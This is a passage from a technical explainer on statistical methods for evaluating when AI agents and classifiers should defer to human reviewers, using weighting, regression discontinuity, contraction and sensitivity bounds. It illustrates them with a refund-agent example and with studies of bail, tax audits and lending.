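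Now suppose the predictions are right, but the company wrongly believes it released 20% of odd cases. Inverse propensity weighting would give 82%. In the doubly robust formula, the released cases match the predictions, so the wrong weight multiplies an average error of zero and the estimate stays at 88%. If both are wrong, the estimate is 91%. For a wrong probability p̂ and a wrong prediction μ̂, the bias is

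E[(1 − p/p̂)(μ̂ − μ)],

where p and μ are the true values. It is a product, so it vanishes if either factor is zero for every kind of case. An operator who made the random draw knows p exactly, and then even a bad prediction model leaves the estimate unbiased. A good one makes it less noisy, as the standard errors below for 1,000 refund cases show.

| Estimator | Estimate with 20 released cases | Estimate with 25 released cases | Standard error |
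|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 88.0% | 91.0% | 3.5 points |
| Self-normalised | 88.0% | 86.7% | 2.6 points |
| Doubly robust, with correct predictions | 88.0% | 88.0% | 2.3 points |

The company would need more than twice as many cases to get from 3.5 points to 2.3 with inverse propensity weighting alone. However, the doubly robust formula requires a measure that can be calculated for each case separately. Kozodoi and colleagues note that this rules out measures based on ranking, such as AUROC.

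### Scoring a classifier on the cases where it abstained

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) applies these methods to classifiers that can decline to answer. The goal is to estimate the score a classifier would have received if it had been forced to answer everything. This score matters when someone may later rely on the hidden answers, or when abstention makes a weak classifier look good. The paper cites a US road-safety investigation into 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

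Hidden confounding is not a problem as long as the classifier has never seen the test labels, because its decision to abstain can then depend only on the input and on chance. Overlap is harder to secure because it requires the classifier to have at least a small probability of answering for every input.

In a simulation with 2,000 cases, two classifiers abstained 80% of the time near their decision boundaries and 20% of the time elsewhere. Their accuracies were 86% and 81% on the cases they answered, but 86% and 74% on all cases, so abstaining made the second classifier look 7 percentage points more accurate than it was.

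Choe and colleagues repeated this simulation 1,000 times to see how often each method's 95% confidence interval missed the true gap between the classifiers. With flexible models of both abstention and accuracy, the doubly robust intervals missed it 5% of the time, as they should, and were half as wide as those from inverse propensity weighting. Intervals based on predicted scores alone missed the gap 91% of the time. When the researchers used linear models for both abstention and accuracy, neither model could fit the true pattern, and the doubly robust intervals missed the gap in every run.

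The same method extends to deferral with little change. The reviewer's results on deferred cases are already recorded, so only the classifier's results on those cases are missing. Random exceptions provide an estimate of the classifier's average score on them, and subtracting that estimate from the reviewer's average score gives the average deferral advantage on deferred cases, before the cost of review.

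### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Older logs often don't record the probability that the system would choose each option. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) estimates these probabilities from how often the old system chose each option for similar cases. This can work even if the system never made a random choice, provided its rule changed over time. If the refund system executed unusual cases in one month and deferred them in the next, and equal numbers arrived in both, each case had in effect a 50% chance of execution, depending on when it arrived. But if the first month's customers were mostly returning Christmas presents, the two groups are not comparable and the method fails.

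Dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in it. If the true release rate for odd cases is 10% and the company estimates 8%, the agent's 60% success rate on them appears to be 75%. Strehl and colleagues limit this by never dividing by less than a floor f. For outcomes between 0 and 1, and true probabilities that never fall below the floor, they prove that the average error is at most

√E[(p − p̂)²] / f,

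taking for each case the option whose probability is furthest off. With a floor of 0.05, a typical error of 0.01 in the probabilities could shift the estimate by up to 0.2.

The floor also biases the estimate. If the refund company sets it at 0.2, each released odd case counts five times instead of ten, and the estimate for executing everything falls from 88% to 82%. Strehl and colleagues consider an underestimate safer because it won't lead anyone to adopt a bad rule. But the direction of the bias depends on how the company scores outcomes. If a success counts as 0 and a failure as −1, the same floor gives too little weight to failures and implies a success rate of 92%. For this reason, Swaminathan and Joachims, who cap the weights instead, first rescale the losses so that the cap makes a rule look worse.

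Strehl and colleagues tested their method on a month of advertising logs, with 35 million page visits for training and 19 million for testing. With a floor of 0.01, the estimated click rate was 1.93% for their learned rule and 1.54% for a random choice among the ads seen on each page. Raising the floor to 0.05 lowered the estimates to 1.32% and 1.11%. The learned rule had the higher estimate at both floors, but the size of the estimates depended heavily on the floor the researchers chose.

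### What the exceptions cost

With only 20 released odd cases, the agent's 60% success rate on them has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 21 points. For a margin of 5 points, the company needs

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

releases. At a 10% release rate, it must wait for about 3,690 odd cases, or 18,450 cases of all kinds. Each release loses an average of 0.25 successes, so the estimate costs about 92 successes. The company suffers about 111 extra failures and saves reviewer time worth about 18 successes. Cutting the release rate to 1% wouldn't lower this cost. The company would still need 369 releases, and would have to wait ten times as long for them.

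It may not need that much precision, though. The existing log already gives an estimate of 0.25 ± 0.22 for the deferral advantage on odd cases, which is enough to favour review. Simple cases need a finer measurement because their deferral advantage is only −0.03, but estimating the reviewer's 97% success rate on them to within 3 points takes about 124 audits, which lose fewer than 4 successes in total. In general, each exception loses |τ(x)| successes on average, so the loss is smallest where the choice between agent and reviewer is close.

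Manapat recommends making exceptions more often near the rule's threshold, releasing many payments that only just qualify for blocking and very few of those with the highest risk scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month and wants to spend that budget where the model is least certain. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) similarly recommends that insurers pick claims to investigate at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk, because investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud.

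Large weights are again a problem when probabilities are very low. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts 10,000 times. On Stripe's chart of model performance over the previous 90 days, the estimates jumped whenever one such payment entered or left the window.

### Random tax audits

Most audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) target returns that look suspicious, but a separate research programme audits returns drawn at random within groups of similar taxpayers. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the programme covered about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014, and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS attributes the cuts since 2016 to declining resources. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers,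 and now includes fewer than 500. Other things being equal, that more than doubles the margin of error for this group.

These audits take place after the taxpayer has filed, and they produce a label, the tax actually owed. Even this label is unreliable, because examiners miss some errors. GAO reports that when the IRS adjusts for the missed errors, the estimated tax lost to individual underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. An operator who treats the reviewer's verdict as the truth could be wrong on a similar scale.

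Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past research audits to simulate the cost of selecting audits at random. They set a budget of 600 audits for each simulated year from 2006 to 2014 and drew the first two years' audits at random to train the model. For the remaining years, they compared selection methods on how much tax each recovered and how well each estimated average underpayment among all taxpayers. The method in the third row of the table gave returns with higher predicted underpayment a higher chance of selection and used inverse propensity weights for the estimate.

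| How the simulation chose audits | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, weighted towards high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
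| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing entirely at random lost more than two-thirds of the revenue. Weighted random selection lost about 5%, a difference within the margin of error, and nearly eliminated the bias. But its estimates varied so much that a single one would typically be further from the truth than the biased estimate in the first row. The model-based estimate in the second row, which used a model trained on all the audits, had the smallest combined bias and variation. Henderson and colleagues reject this method for public agencies, which often need a guarantee that their estimates are unbiased. A company tuning a deferral rule has no such duty and might reasonably prefer the model-based estimate.

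### Is random deferral practical?

Palomba and colleagues dismiss the assumption behind the work of Choe and colleagues as "impractical in the context of deferring systems". That describes existing practice well, since most systems in their field defer whenever a score crosses a threshold, but it is less convincing as a limit on what operators could do. An operator who controls the software can add a random draw with a few lines of code, and Stripe did so in a system that handles real money.

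An outside auditor has no such control. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of the classifier that shows its answer in at least an agreed fraction of the cases where it would abstain. They concede that this conflicts with normal use, where a classifier often abstains because it is unsuited to the case. An evaluator can still score the answer without acting on it, but an agent has to act before anyone can see the result.

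The objection is therefore strongest for actions that are dangerous or impossible to undo. The 369 releases in the refund example would include about 148 failures, compared with about 37 if reviewers had decided the same cases. A company can absorb that many mishandled refunds, but not that many wrongly deleted customer databases. Random releases also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If none of the 369 caused a disaster, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate was below about 0.8%. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a disaster.

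For such actions, the operator has to set the release probability to zero, and no weighting can then replace the missing outcomes. Releasing only low-stakes cases helps only in part. If the company releases only odd claims under $50, it learns how the agent handles small odd claims but nothing about large ones.

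## Logged proposals and cases near the threshold

An operator who can't risk random exceptions to the deferral rule still has two sources of evidence in an ordinary log. The agent may have saved what it proposed for each deferred case, and with a fixed threshold, the agent decides some cases and defers others that are nearly identical. Palomba and colleagues analyze what can be learned from each source about a classifier that defers some cases to a person.

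### Scoring both answers to a deferred case

Suppose the log contains the model's answer f(x) for every case, the human's answer h(x) for every deferred case, and the true label y. For a deferred case i, the effect of deferring is

τᵢ = 1{h(xᵢ) = yᵢ} − 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}.

Each deferred case scores 1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average score over the n₁ deferred cases is the effect on the deferred, τ_D. Computing it, like prefix branching, requires neither overlap nor the absence of hidden confounding.

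Studies of deferral usually report a different number, the accuracy of the whole system minus the accuracy of the model alone. On the cases the model keeps, the two give the same answer, so the whole difference comes from the deferred cases:

accuracy gain = (n₁/n) · τ_D.

In the refund log, reviewers handled 220 of the 1,000 cases and settled an expected 200.8 correctly. The agent would have settled 146 of the same 220 correctly. The effect on the deferred is therefore 54.8/220, or 24.9 percentage points, and the accuracy gain across all 1,000 cases is 54.8/1,000, or 5.5 points.

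Very different deferral rules can produce similar accuracy gains. On CIFAR-10H, a set of everyday photographs, one system gained 2.4 points by deferring 90% of the images and 2.6 points by deferring 10%. The gain per deferred image, τ_D, was 2.7 points when it deferred 90% and 27.7 points when it deferred 10%. An auditor can calculate τ_D by dividing the overall accuracy gain by the share of images deferred, without seeing any of the model's withheld answers.

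Stored proposals can show that a rule defers too much, but not that it defers too little, because no reviewer saw the cases the agent kept. The average effect of deferral can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on the deferred patients by an estimated 26.2 points for men and 14.5 points for women (p = 0.005). The result for women missed only the very strict cutoff of 0.000075 that Palomba and colleagues used because they ran hundreds of tests, so their conclusion that deferral benefited men but not women is too strong.

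### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Often only one answer exists per case. A rule that defers whenever a score k(x) reaches a threshold κ also leaves no overlap between the scores of deferred and non-deferred cases. But cases that score just below κ should closely resemble those that score just above it. Regression discontinuity, a method economists use to study programmes with an eligibility cutoff, compares these two groups.

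The method assumes continuity. The average of Y(act) among cases with a given score must not jump at κ, and neither must the average of Y(defer). Any jump in the recorded outcomes is then due to the change of path:

τ_κ = lim(k↓κ) E[Y | k] − lim(k↑κ) E[Y | k] = E[Y(defer) − Y(act) | k = κ].

Unrecorded information doesn't bias the comparison at the threshold as long as it varies smoothly with the score. For example, the log can omit receipts if customers just below the threshold attach them about as often as those just above it.

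To estimate the jump, an analyst fits one line to the cases below the threshold κ and another to those above it, giving more weight to cases near κ, and takes the difference between the two lines at κ. Suppose the refund agent's success rate falls as cases get stranger and reaches 78% at the threshold, where the line for reviewed cases starts at 93%. Deferring gains 15 percentage points there, or 10 after subtracting the cost of review.

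The estimate is local, which means that it applies only to cases at the threshold. It says nothing about the strangest claims, which the agent never handles. It does show which way to move the threshold. Raising κ slightly switches a few borderline cases from review to the agent, and each loses τ_κ on average. If g(κ) is the density of cases at the threshold, then

dV/dκ = −g(κ) · τ_κ,

with outcomes measured net of costs. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) presents regression discontinuity in this way, as the marginal effect of a change in policy. The refund company should lower its threshold and defer more, and it should stop when the jump shrinks to the cost of review.

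The method needs many cases near the threshold. With 100 cases on each side, the refund company's estimate of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 19 points, because a fitted line is roughly twice as uncertain at its end as a plain average.

### Results for seven deferring systems

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on one synthetic and four real datasets. The simplest system defers when the classifier is unsure, while others train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The researchers set each system's threshold to reach a chosen coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, and measured the effects on a held-out fifth of the data.

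On the synthetic data, the sign of the local effect correctly showed whether the system should defer more or less. The most accurate system had an accuracy of 90.0% at a coverage of 0.40. At a coverage of 0.20, the local effect was −0.356, so the model was better than the human on borderline cases and should have kept more of them. At 0.60, the effect was +0.485, so the system should have deferred more. In theory, the effect should be close to zero near the best threshold. The estimates were −0.345 at 0.40 and +0.288 at 0.50, neither of them statistically significant, so only the change of sign shows where the best threshold is.

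The table shows the most accurate system on each dataset, with effects in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that passed the strict significance cutoff.

| Dataset | Effect if humans decide everything | Effect on the deferred, coverage 0.90 | Local effect, coverage 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | +8.3* | +40.2* | +37.2* |
| CIFAR-10H | +1.8 | +27.7* | +26.0 |
| Hate speech (tweets) | +3.1* | +29.5* | +34.8* |
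| Chest X-rays | +3.9 | +17.9* | +16.7 |
| Galaxy Zoo | −10.0* | +9.6 | +21.1 |

Most local effects on real data were not significant. The test sets were small, with fewer than 900 X-rays, and the local estimate gives much weight only to cases near the threshold. If scores rank cases well, borderline cases should also benefit less from deferral than the average deferred case. On hate speech and Galaxy Zoo, the local estimate was higher than the average for deferred cases, which may be noise or a sign that the scores rank cases poorly.

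In Galaxy Zoo, people classify photographs of galaxies as smooth or not. The true label was the majority view of 30 annotators, and the "human" was one of them chosen at random, who was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the model alone. Deferring most of the images therefore lowered accuracy, and the gains from deferring only 10% or 20% were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation. However, only about 200 images were deferred at a coverage of 0.90, so the safer conclusion is that they found no reliable improvement.

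The local estimates for Galaxy Zoo also failed the usual checks. A test for jumps at false thresholds, where the path doesn't change, found significant ones. Another check is for a sudden change in the number of cases at the real threshold. Most of the images had almost the same score, so a tiny change in score could go with a large change in accuracy. An agent that rates its confidence only in round numbers would cause similar problems. These checks can reveal a violation of continuity, but passing them doesn't prove that continuity holds.

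### Thresholds that change people's behaviour

Customers may learn where a threshold lies. If the refund agent pays claims under $50 without review, some people will claim $49, and the cases on the two sides will no longer be alike. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) mentions irregularities in Chilean class sizes that ruined this kind of comparison. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) adds that a threshold can change incentives for everyone on both sides. The jump at the threshold does not include that effect, so a company could correctly measure the value of reviewing a $50 claim and still overlook the extra claims its policy attracts.

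Moving a threshold changes the mix of cases reviewers see, which may also change their judgements and therefore Y(defer). In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each classified 150 galaxies of the kind a deferring system had passed on. Participants recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when half of their images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. The smooth galaxies came from the same pool in both conditions, so the mix itself must have affected people's judgement. The participants were online workers who received no feedback, and professional reviewers may be less sensitive to the mix.

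A company that has used several thresholds can learn about the effect of deferring at more than one score. If it deferred claims scoring above 0.7 in spring and above 0.8 in summer, it has seen both deferred and undeferred claims with scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Comparing them requires the two seasons' cases to be alike. Rules with many conditions are harder to analyse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that machine-learning systems often have boundaries in many dimensions, whereas the standard method assumes a single score.

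### When an agent's proposal has no correct answer

Scoring a stored proposal requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone did. A refund claim has one because the customer either was or wasn't entitled to the money. A marketing email doesn't, since its value depends on how people react to it. A proposal to delete a file can be only partly scored. If someone later needs the file, the company learns that the proposal was wrong, but not how much damage the deletion would have done.

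Treating the reviewer's decision as the correct answer guarantees a result in favour of deferring. The reviewer is then right every time, and τ_D becomes the share of cases in which the agent disagreed, which can't be negative. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a related practice, in which developers replay a deployed agent's recorded decisions and measure how often a smaller model makes the same ones. Agreement is a reasonable test of whether the smaller model can imitate the larger one, but it doesn't measure whether either model chose well, so the developers add a blinded human evaluation.

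Research on agents that operate phones and websites shows that such matching can mislead. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that several actions may be right at a given step, while the usual tests accept only the recorded one. In *UI-S1* (2025), scores on one such test explained 47% of the variation in success on live phone tasks, while scores on a test that let each model continue from its own earlier actions explained 93%. *OpenCUA* (2025) also found a clear correlation with live success when it scored agents against several acceptable actions for each step. A company could likewise ask reviewers to list every settlement they would accept, so that the agent doesn't lose credit for offering a replacement where the reviewer chose a refund.

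Even a good list covers only single steps, and an agent can recover from a bad step. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher in live tests than in recorded ones, and attributes this to the freedom to explore and correct errors. If so, scoring proposals in isolation would make the agent look worse than it is and favour too much deferral.

Regression discontinuity avoids this problem because it doesn't require a correct answer for each case. It compares what happened on each side of the threshold, so the outcome can be money, complaints or time. But it can't help with actions that the company always sends to review, such as deleting a customer's database, because the agent never executes them without review and there is no second group to compare.

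### Bounds from counterfactual correctness

When the consequences of a proposal are unknown, a correct answer, if one exists, may still limit what they could have been. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, develop this idea for models that advise people. They want to predict a new model's results from a randomised trial of older ones.

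They extend *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025), which considers a hospital that lowers the risk score at which a model alerts doctors. Patients with scores between the new and old thresholds never triggered an alert in the trial, so Chen and Oberst can assume only that these patients' outcomes lie between the worst and best possible values, Y_min and Y_max.

Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues narrow the range by checking whether the new model's prediction would have been correct. They assume that, for the same person, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Let μ be the average outcome in the trial for similar people with the same true label. Where no closer match exists in the trial, the new model's average outcome for them lies

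- between μ and Y_max, if the new prediction is right and the trial's was wrong;
- between Y_min and μ, if the new prediction is wrong and the trial's was right.

A test of the bounds used records of 1,891 defendants and simulated how judges and defendants would respond to alerts, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering an alert threshold raised the share of defendants flagged from 28.1% to 80.2%. For that change, the earlier method's bounds were 0.704 apart, while the new bounds were 0.331 apart, running from 0.430 to 0.761 around a true value of 0.726. For a retrained model that flagged 45.6% of defendants, the earlier bounds were 0.362 apart and the new ones 0.121. The bounds are narrower when the new model departs less from what the trial covered.

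The method can also use records from before any model existed, treating them as a trial in which the model always made a "neutral" prediction, such as deferring to the human. Such records resemble a log of deferred cases. Suppose the refund company wants to know how many customers would have stayed if the agent had handled the 180 unusual claims that went to review. Under review, 90% stayed, whether or not the agent's stored proposal was correct. An audit finds that 108 proposals were correct and 72 were wrong. By the assumption, at least 90% of the 108 customers with correct proposals would have stayed. Because deferral is neither a right nor a wrong answer about the claim, the assumption doesn't limit how many of the other 72 would have stayed. The overall share therefore lies between 54% and 100%, which rules out a very low share but is too wide a range to show whether review was worthwhile.

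The assumption may also be wrong for this outcome, because a customer who wasn't entitled to a refund may stay if a reviewer pays by mistake and leave if the agent correctly refuses. The bounds make sense only if correct decisions also help the outcome the company is measuring. A trial can reveal a violation if average outcomes were worse under the model that was right than under the one that was wrong, but a log in which every odd claim went to review doesn't allow that comparison.

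The true label must also exist for most cases, and the prediction must not influence it. In one experiment, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues hid the labels of defendants whom judges had not released without bail, labels that a real court record would lack. The width of the bounds grew from 0.140 to 0.204. The bounds still contained the true value, but the researchers caution that the missing labels violated their assumptions and that the result may not hold for other data.

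## Hidden information and cases always handled the same way

Without random exceptions, a log may have hidden confounding, missing overlap or both, and reweighting fixes neither. An operator can still bound the error, or find a comparison that avoids it, but only by making an assumption they can't confirm from the log.

### A note that nobody logged

Hidden confounding can be strong enough to change a decision. Suppose staff let the agent handle 20 of the 200 odd refund cases because of a reassuring note that the log doesn't record, and the agent settled 17 of them correctly. Reweighting gives

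722/0.95 + 17/0.10 = 760 + 170 = 930

successes per 1,000 cases, or 93%. If the agent would settle 60% of all odd cases correctly, the true figure for executing everything is still 88%.

The five-point error comes entirely from the odd cases. The agent's logged success rate on them is 85%, the same as the reviewer's after subtracting the cost of review. The estimated advantage of deferring is therefore zero, although the true advantage is 0.25, and the company would see no reason to keep paying for reviews.

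### Contraction: comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Contraction, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed for bail decisions, avoids the problem of hidden information by using differences between decision-makers. It requires several people who screen the same kind of case but approve different shares of cases, and the cases must be assigned to them as if at random.

Suppose each of the company's reviewers receives 100 odd claims and can either release each one to the agent or settle it personally. The company wants to know whether a risk model would choose which claims to release better than the reviewers do.

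1. Find the most lenient reviewer. This person released 60 claims, and the agent failed on 15 of them.
2. Pick a stricter reviewer for comparison. This one released 40 claims, and the agent failed on 10.
3. Rank the lenient reviewer's 60 released claims by the model's predicted risk and take back the riskiest 20, so that 40 remain.
4. Count the failures among those 40. If the agent had failed on 9 of the 20 claims taken back, 6 failures remain.

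At the same release rate, the model's selection leads to 6 failures per 100 claims and the strict reviewer's leads to 10. The company observed every outcome used in this calculation, so the result holds even if notes swayed the lenient reviewer. The two sets of 100 claims are comparable because claims were assigned at random. The comparison would be invalid if the strict reviewer worked nights and the night claims were worse.

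The method can't evaluate a rule that releases more than 60% of claims, the share that the most lenient reviewer released. It also never reconsiders the 40 claims that this reviewer held back, although the model might have released some of them. The 6 failures therefore measure the lenient reviewer and the model working in sequence, and they measure the model alone only if it would have held back the same 40 claims. Rambachan and colleagues make the related point that this kind of evaluation returns one value from a range that the data allow.

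They also show how to calculate a range from random assignment. The agent's success rate on all odd claims is at least the share that a reviewer released and the agent settled correctly, and at most that share plus the share the reviewer held back. The lenient reviewer's claims give a range of 45% to 85%, and the strict reviewer's give 30% to 90%. Because both reviewers received the same kind of claims, both ranges must hold, so the success rate is between 45% and 85%. If reviewers are worth 85% on odd claims after costs, as before, sending all of them to review is at least as good as releasing them all.

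Contraction supplies only half of the comparison for a deferral rule. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so counting failures among released defendants covers everyone. But a refund claim that the model takes back still needs settling, and the lenient reviewer never settled those 20 claims, so the company would have to estimate Y(defer) for them from other claims.

### What the bail comparisons found

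Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to New York City judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They compared the additional defendants whom stricter judges detained with those a risk model would have chosen to detain from among the people lenient judges released. For the same increase in detention, the model's choices would have reduced crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by about three-quarters more than the stricter judges' choices did. The model could also have matched the stricter judges' reduction with about half as many additional detentions.

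A second simulation, in which the model redecided every case, suggested that the city could reduce crime by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or detain about 42% fewer people without an increase in crime. These larger figures are less certain because the model would release some people whom judges had detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released, then checked how the results changed if detained defendants were riskier than they looked.

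Judges may also have had reasons that the comparison leaves out. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data with a framework developed by Rambachan, which tests whether a judge could have made the recorded decisions while predicting risk accurately, given some unrecorded information and the judge's own preferences. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan examined 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32% of the city's judges made decisions that did not fit this explanation. This is fairly strong evidence that those judges made real mistakes. Hidden information or different priorities could still explain the other judges' decisions, so a model that appears to beat them may only be optimised for a different goal.

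### The marginal sensitivity model

Many companies have no randomly assigned reviewers. They can still ask how strong the hidden information would have to be to change a decision, and the marginal sensitivity model makes this question precise. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent handled a case of description x. Let p(x, y) be the same probability among cases where the agent's result would be y. The two are equal if there is no hidden confounding. The model allows the odds to differ by at most a factor of Λ:

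1/Λ ≤ [p(x, y) / (1 − p(x, y))] ÷ [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] ≤ Λ

Setting Λ = 1 rules out hidden confounding. If the execution rate is 10%, the odds of execution are 1:9. With Λ = 2, the odds can range from 1:18 (about 5%) to 2:9 (about 18%), depending on how the case would turn out.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the middle equals the frequency of outcome y among executed cases divided by its frequency among deferred ones. So no outcome can be more than Λ times as common in one group as in the other.

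Take the original refund log, in which the agent succeeded on 12 of the 20 odd cases it handled, or 60%. With Λ = 2, its success rate on the deferred odd cases would be at least 60%/2 = 30%. Its failure rate on them would be at least 40%/2 = 20%, so its success rate could be at most 80%. Executed cases are a tenth of the total, which gives

lowest: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33

highest: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.78.

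The next table repeats this for other values of Λ and subtracts the agent's success rate from the reviewer's net value, held at 85%.

| Λ | Agent's success rate on all odd cases | Deferral advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.25 |
| 1.5 | 42% to 72% | +0.13 to +0.43 |
| 2 | 33% to 78% | +0.07 to +0.52 |
| 3 | 24% to 84% | +0.01 to +0.61 |
| 5 | 17% to 89% | −0.04 to +0.68 |
| No limit | 6% to 96% | −0.11 to +0.79 |

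In this range of Λ, the highest possible success rate is 0.96 − 0.36/Λ, which reaches 85% when Λ is about 3.3. Below that value of Λ, deferring odd cases is better on average, whatever information is missing from the log. But the 3.3 figure ignores sampling error, which is large with only 20 cases. If the agent's long-run success rate on executed odd cases were one standard error higher, at 71%, the conclusion would hold only up to a Λ of about 2.2.

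The log doesn't show whether 3.3 is a large value for Λ, but the fields it does contain give some idea. Suppose the company had not recorded which cases were simple and which were odd. The agent failed on 5.9% of the cases it executed and would have failed on 33.6% of those it deferred, so the company would have needed a Λ of 5.7 for its range to include the true rate. Omitting one field can therefore require a Λ larger than the 3.3 that would overturn the decision. The unlogged note is a milder example. The agent failed on 15% of the odd cases it executed and would have failed on 43% of those it deferred, so the range would have excluded the true rate for any Λ below about 2.9.

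The direction of the bias may be easier to judge than its size. Review would be a mistake on odd cases only if the agent would fail on just 12% or so of the deferred ones, compared with 40% of those it handled. That would require staff to have kept the easier cases. If the operator is confident that staff kept the harder ones, the agent's logged 60% success rate is an upper bound, and no value of Λ overturns the decision to defer.

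With no limit on Λ, the range becomes a worst-case bound, in which every unseen outcome could be a success or a failure. Such bounds can be too wide to show who should handle a case, even when few outcomes are missing. The log lacks the agent's outcome for only 5% of simple cases, so the agent's success rate on all simple cases is between 90.3% and 95.3%. The reviewer is worth 92% on these cases, which falls inside that range, so either could be the better choice.

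### Limiting outcomes instead of past choices

Few people could say whether an unrecorded impression doubled or tripled a judge's odds of releasing someone. Rambachan and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the outcomes directly. They define

δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | not selected, x) − P(Y = 1 | selected, x),

where selected cases are the ones with recorded outcomes. If μ₁(x) is the rate among selected cases, the rate among all cases is

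μ(x) = μ₁(x) + P(not selected | x) · δ(x).

The analyst then sets limits on δ(x). Setting it to zero assumes there is no hidden confounding, and letting it take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. Between these extremes, the analyst could assume that the unseen rate is at most Γ times the observed one. Rambachan and colleagues show that the marginal sensitivity model implies limits of this form, so an analyst can move from one to the other.

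They tried this on 372,346 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. In this test, they assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

| What they measured | No hidden confounding | With hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of a credit score | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (Γ = 2) |
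| AUROC of the score | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (Γ = 1.5) |

The AUROC result is more worrying. A fairly modest Γ allows both 0.575, at which the score barely ranks applicants better than chance, and 0.705, at which it might be useful. The size of the squared error is odd, since predicting 2% for everybody would give an error of about 0.02 if the evaluation data had the same default rate. How much the range widens is more informative than where it lies.

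Allowing for hidden confounding could also change who gets a loan. The researchers compared the ordinary score with one based on the highest default risk allowed by Γ = 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applicants, switching scores would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

Other questions can sometimes be answered more firmly, such as whether the score is less accurate for applicants with lower incomes. Among funded applicants, the score's squared error was 0.169 for those with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The ranges for the two groups did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69. To dismiss the gap, someone would have to argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A bank's credit staff could have an informed opinion about that claim, unlike most statements about Λ.

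A second outcome that the bank observes for every applicant can narrow the range further. Suppose that for 95% of funded applicants, a loan default and a credit-card default either both happen or both don't. Suppose also that 3% of unfunded applicants default on a card. If the two outcomes match equally often for unfunded applicants, their loan default rate must be between 2% and 8%, a much narrower range than 0% to 100%. The bank can't check that the outcomes match equally often in both groups, because it never sees whether unfunded applicants would have repaid the loan.

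### Choosing between rules without knowing their exact value

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether another rule is better, not how good each rule is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this idea to algorithms that affect two groups of people. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm is at least as accurate for each group, at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. Here accuracy is the rate of correct classifications, and fairness means that the two groups receive each decision at similar rates.

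When some outcomes are missing, the existing algorithm's accuracy and the location of the frontier are both unknown. The paper gives a test for whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put the existing algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the paper constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

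Such a guarantee is possible if, for example, a lender has approved 80% of a group of similar applicants and 90% of those approved repaid. Even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, 72% of the whole group would repay. Predicting repayment for the group is therefore more accurate than predicting default, and no hidden information could reverse this. The same reasoning would apply to a deferral rule wherever the bounds on τ(x) are both positive or both negative. The method is new and, according to the October 2026 draft, applications to real data are still under way, so it isn't yet clear how often real logs allow a replacement with this much certainty.

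### When the agent never handled an odd case

Each of these methods starts from the observed rate for a single description of a case and estimates how far the unseen rate might be from it. If the company has always deferred odd cases, they have no observed rate. The agent's 95% success rate on simple cases contributes 76 percentage points to the success rate of a rule that executes everything. The odd cases could add 0 to 20 points, so the rule could succeed on 76% to 96% of cases.

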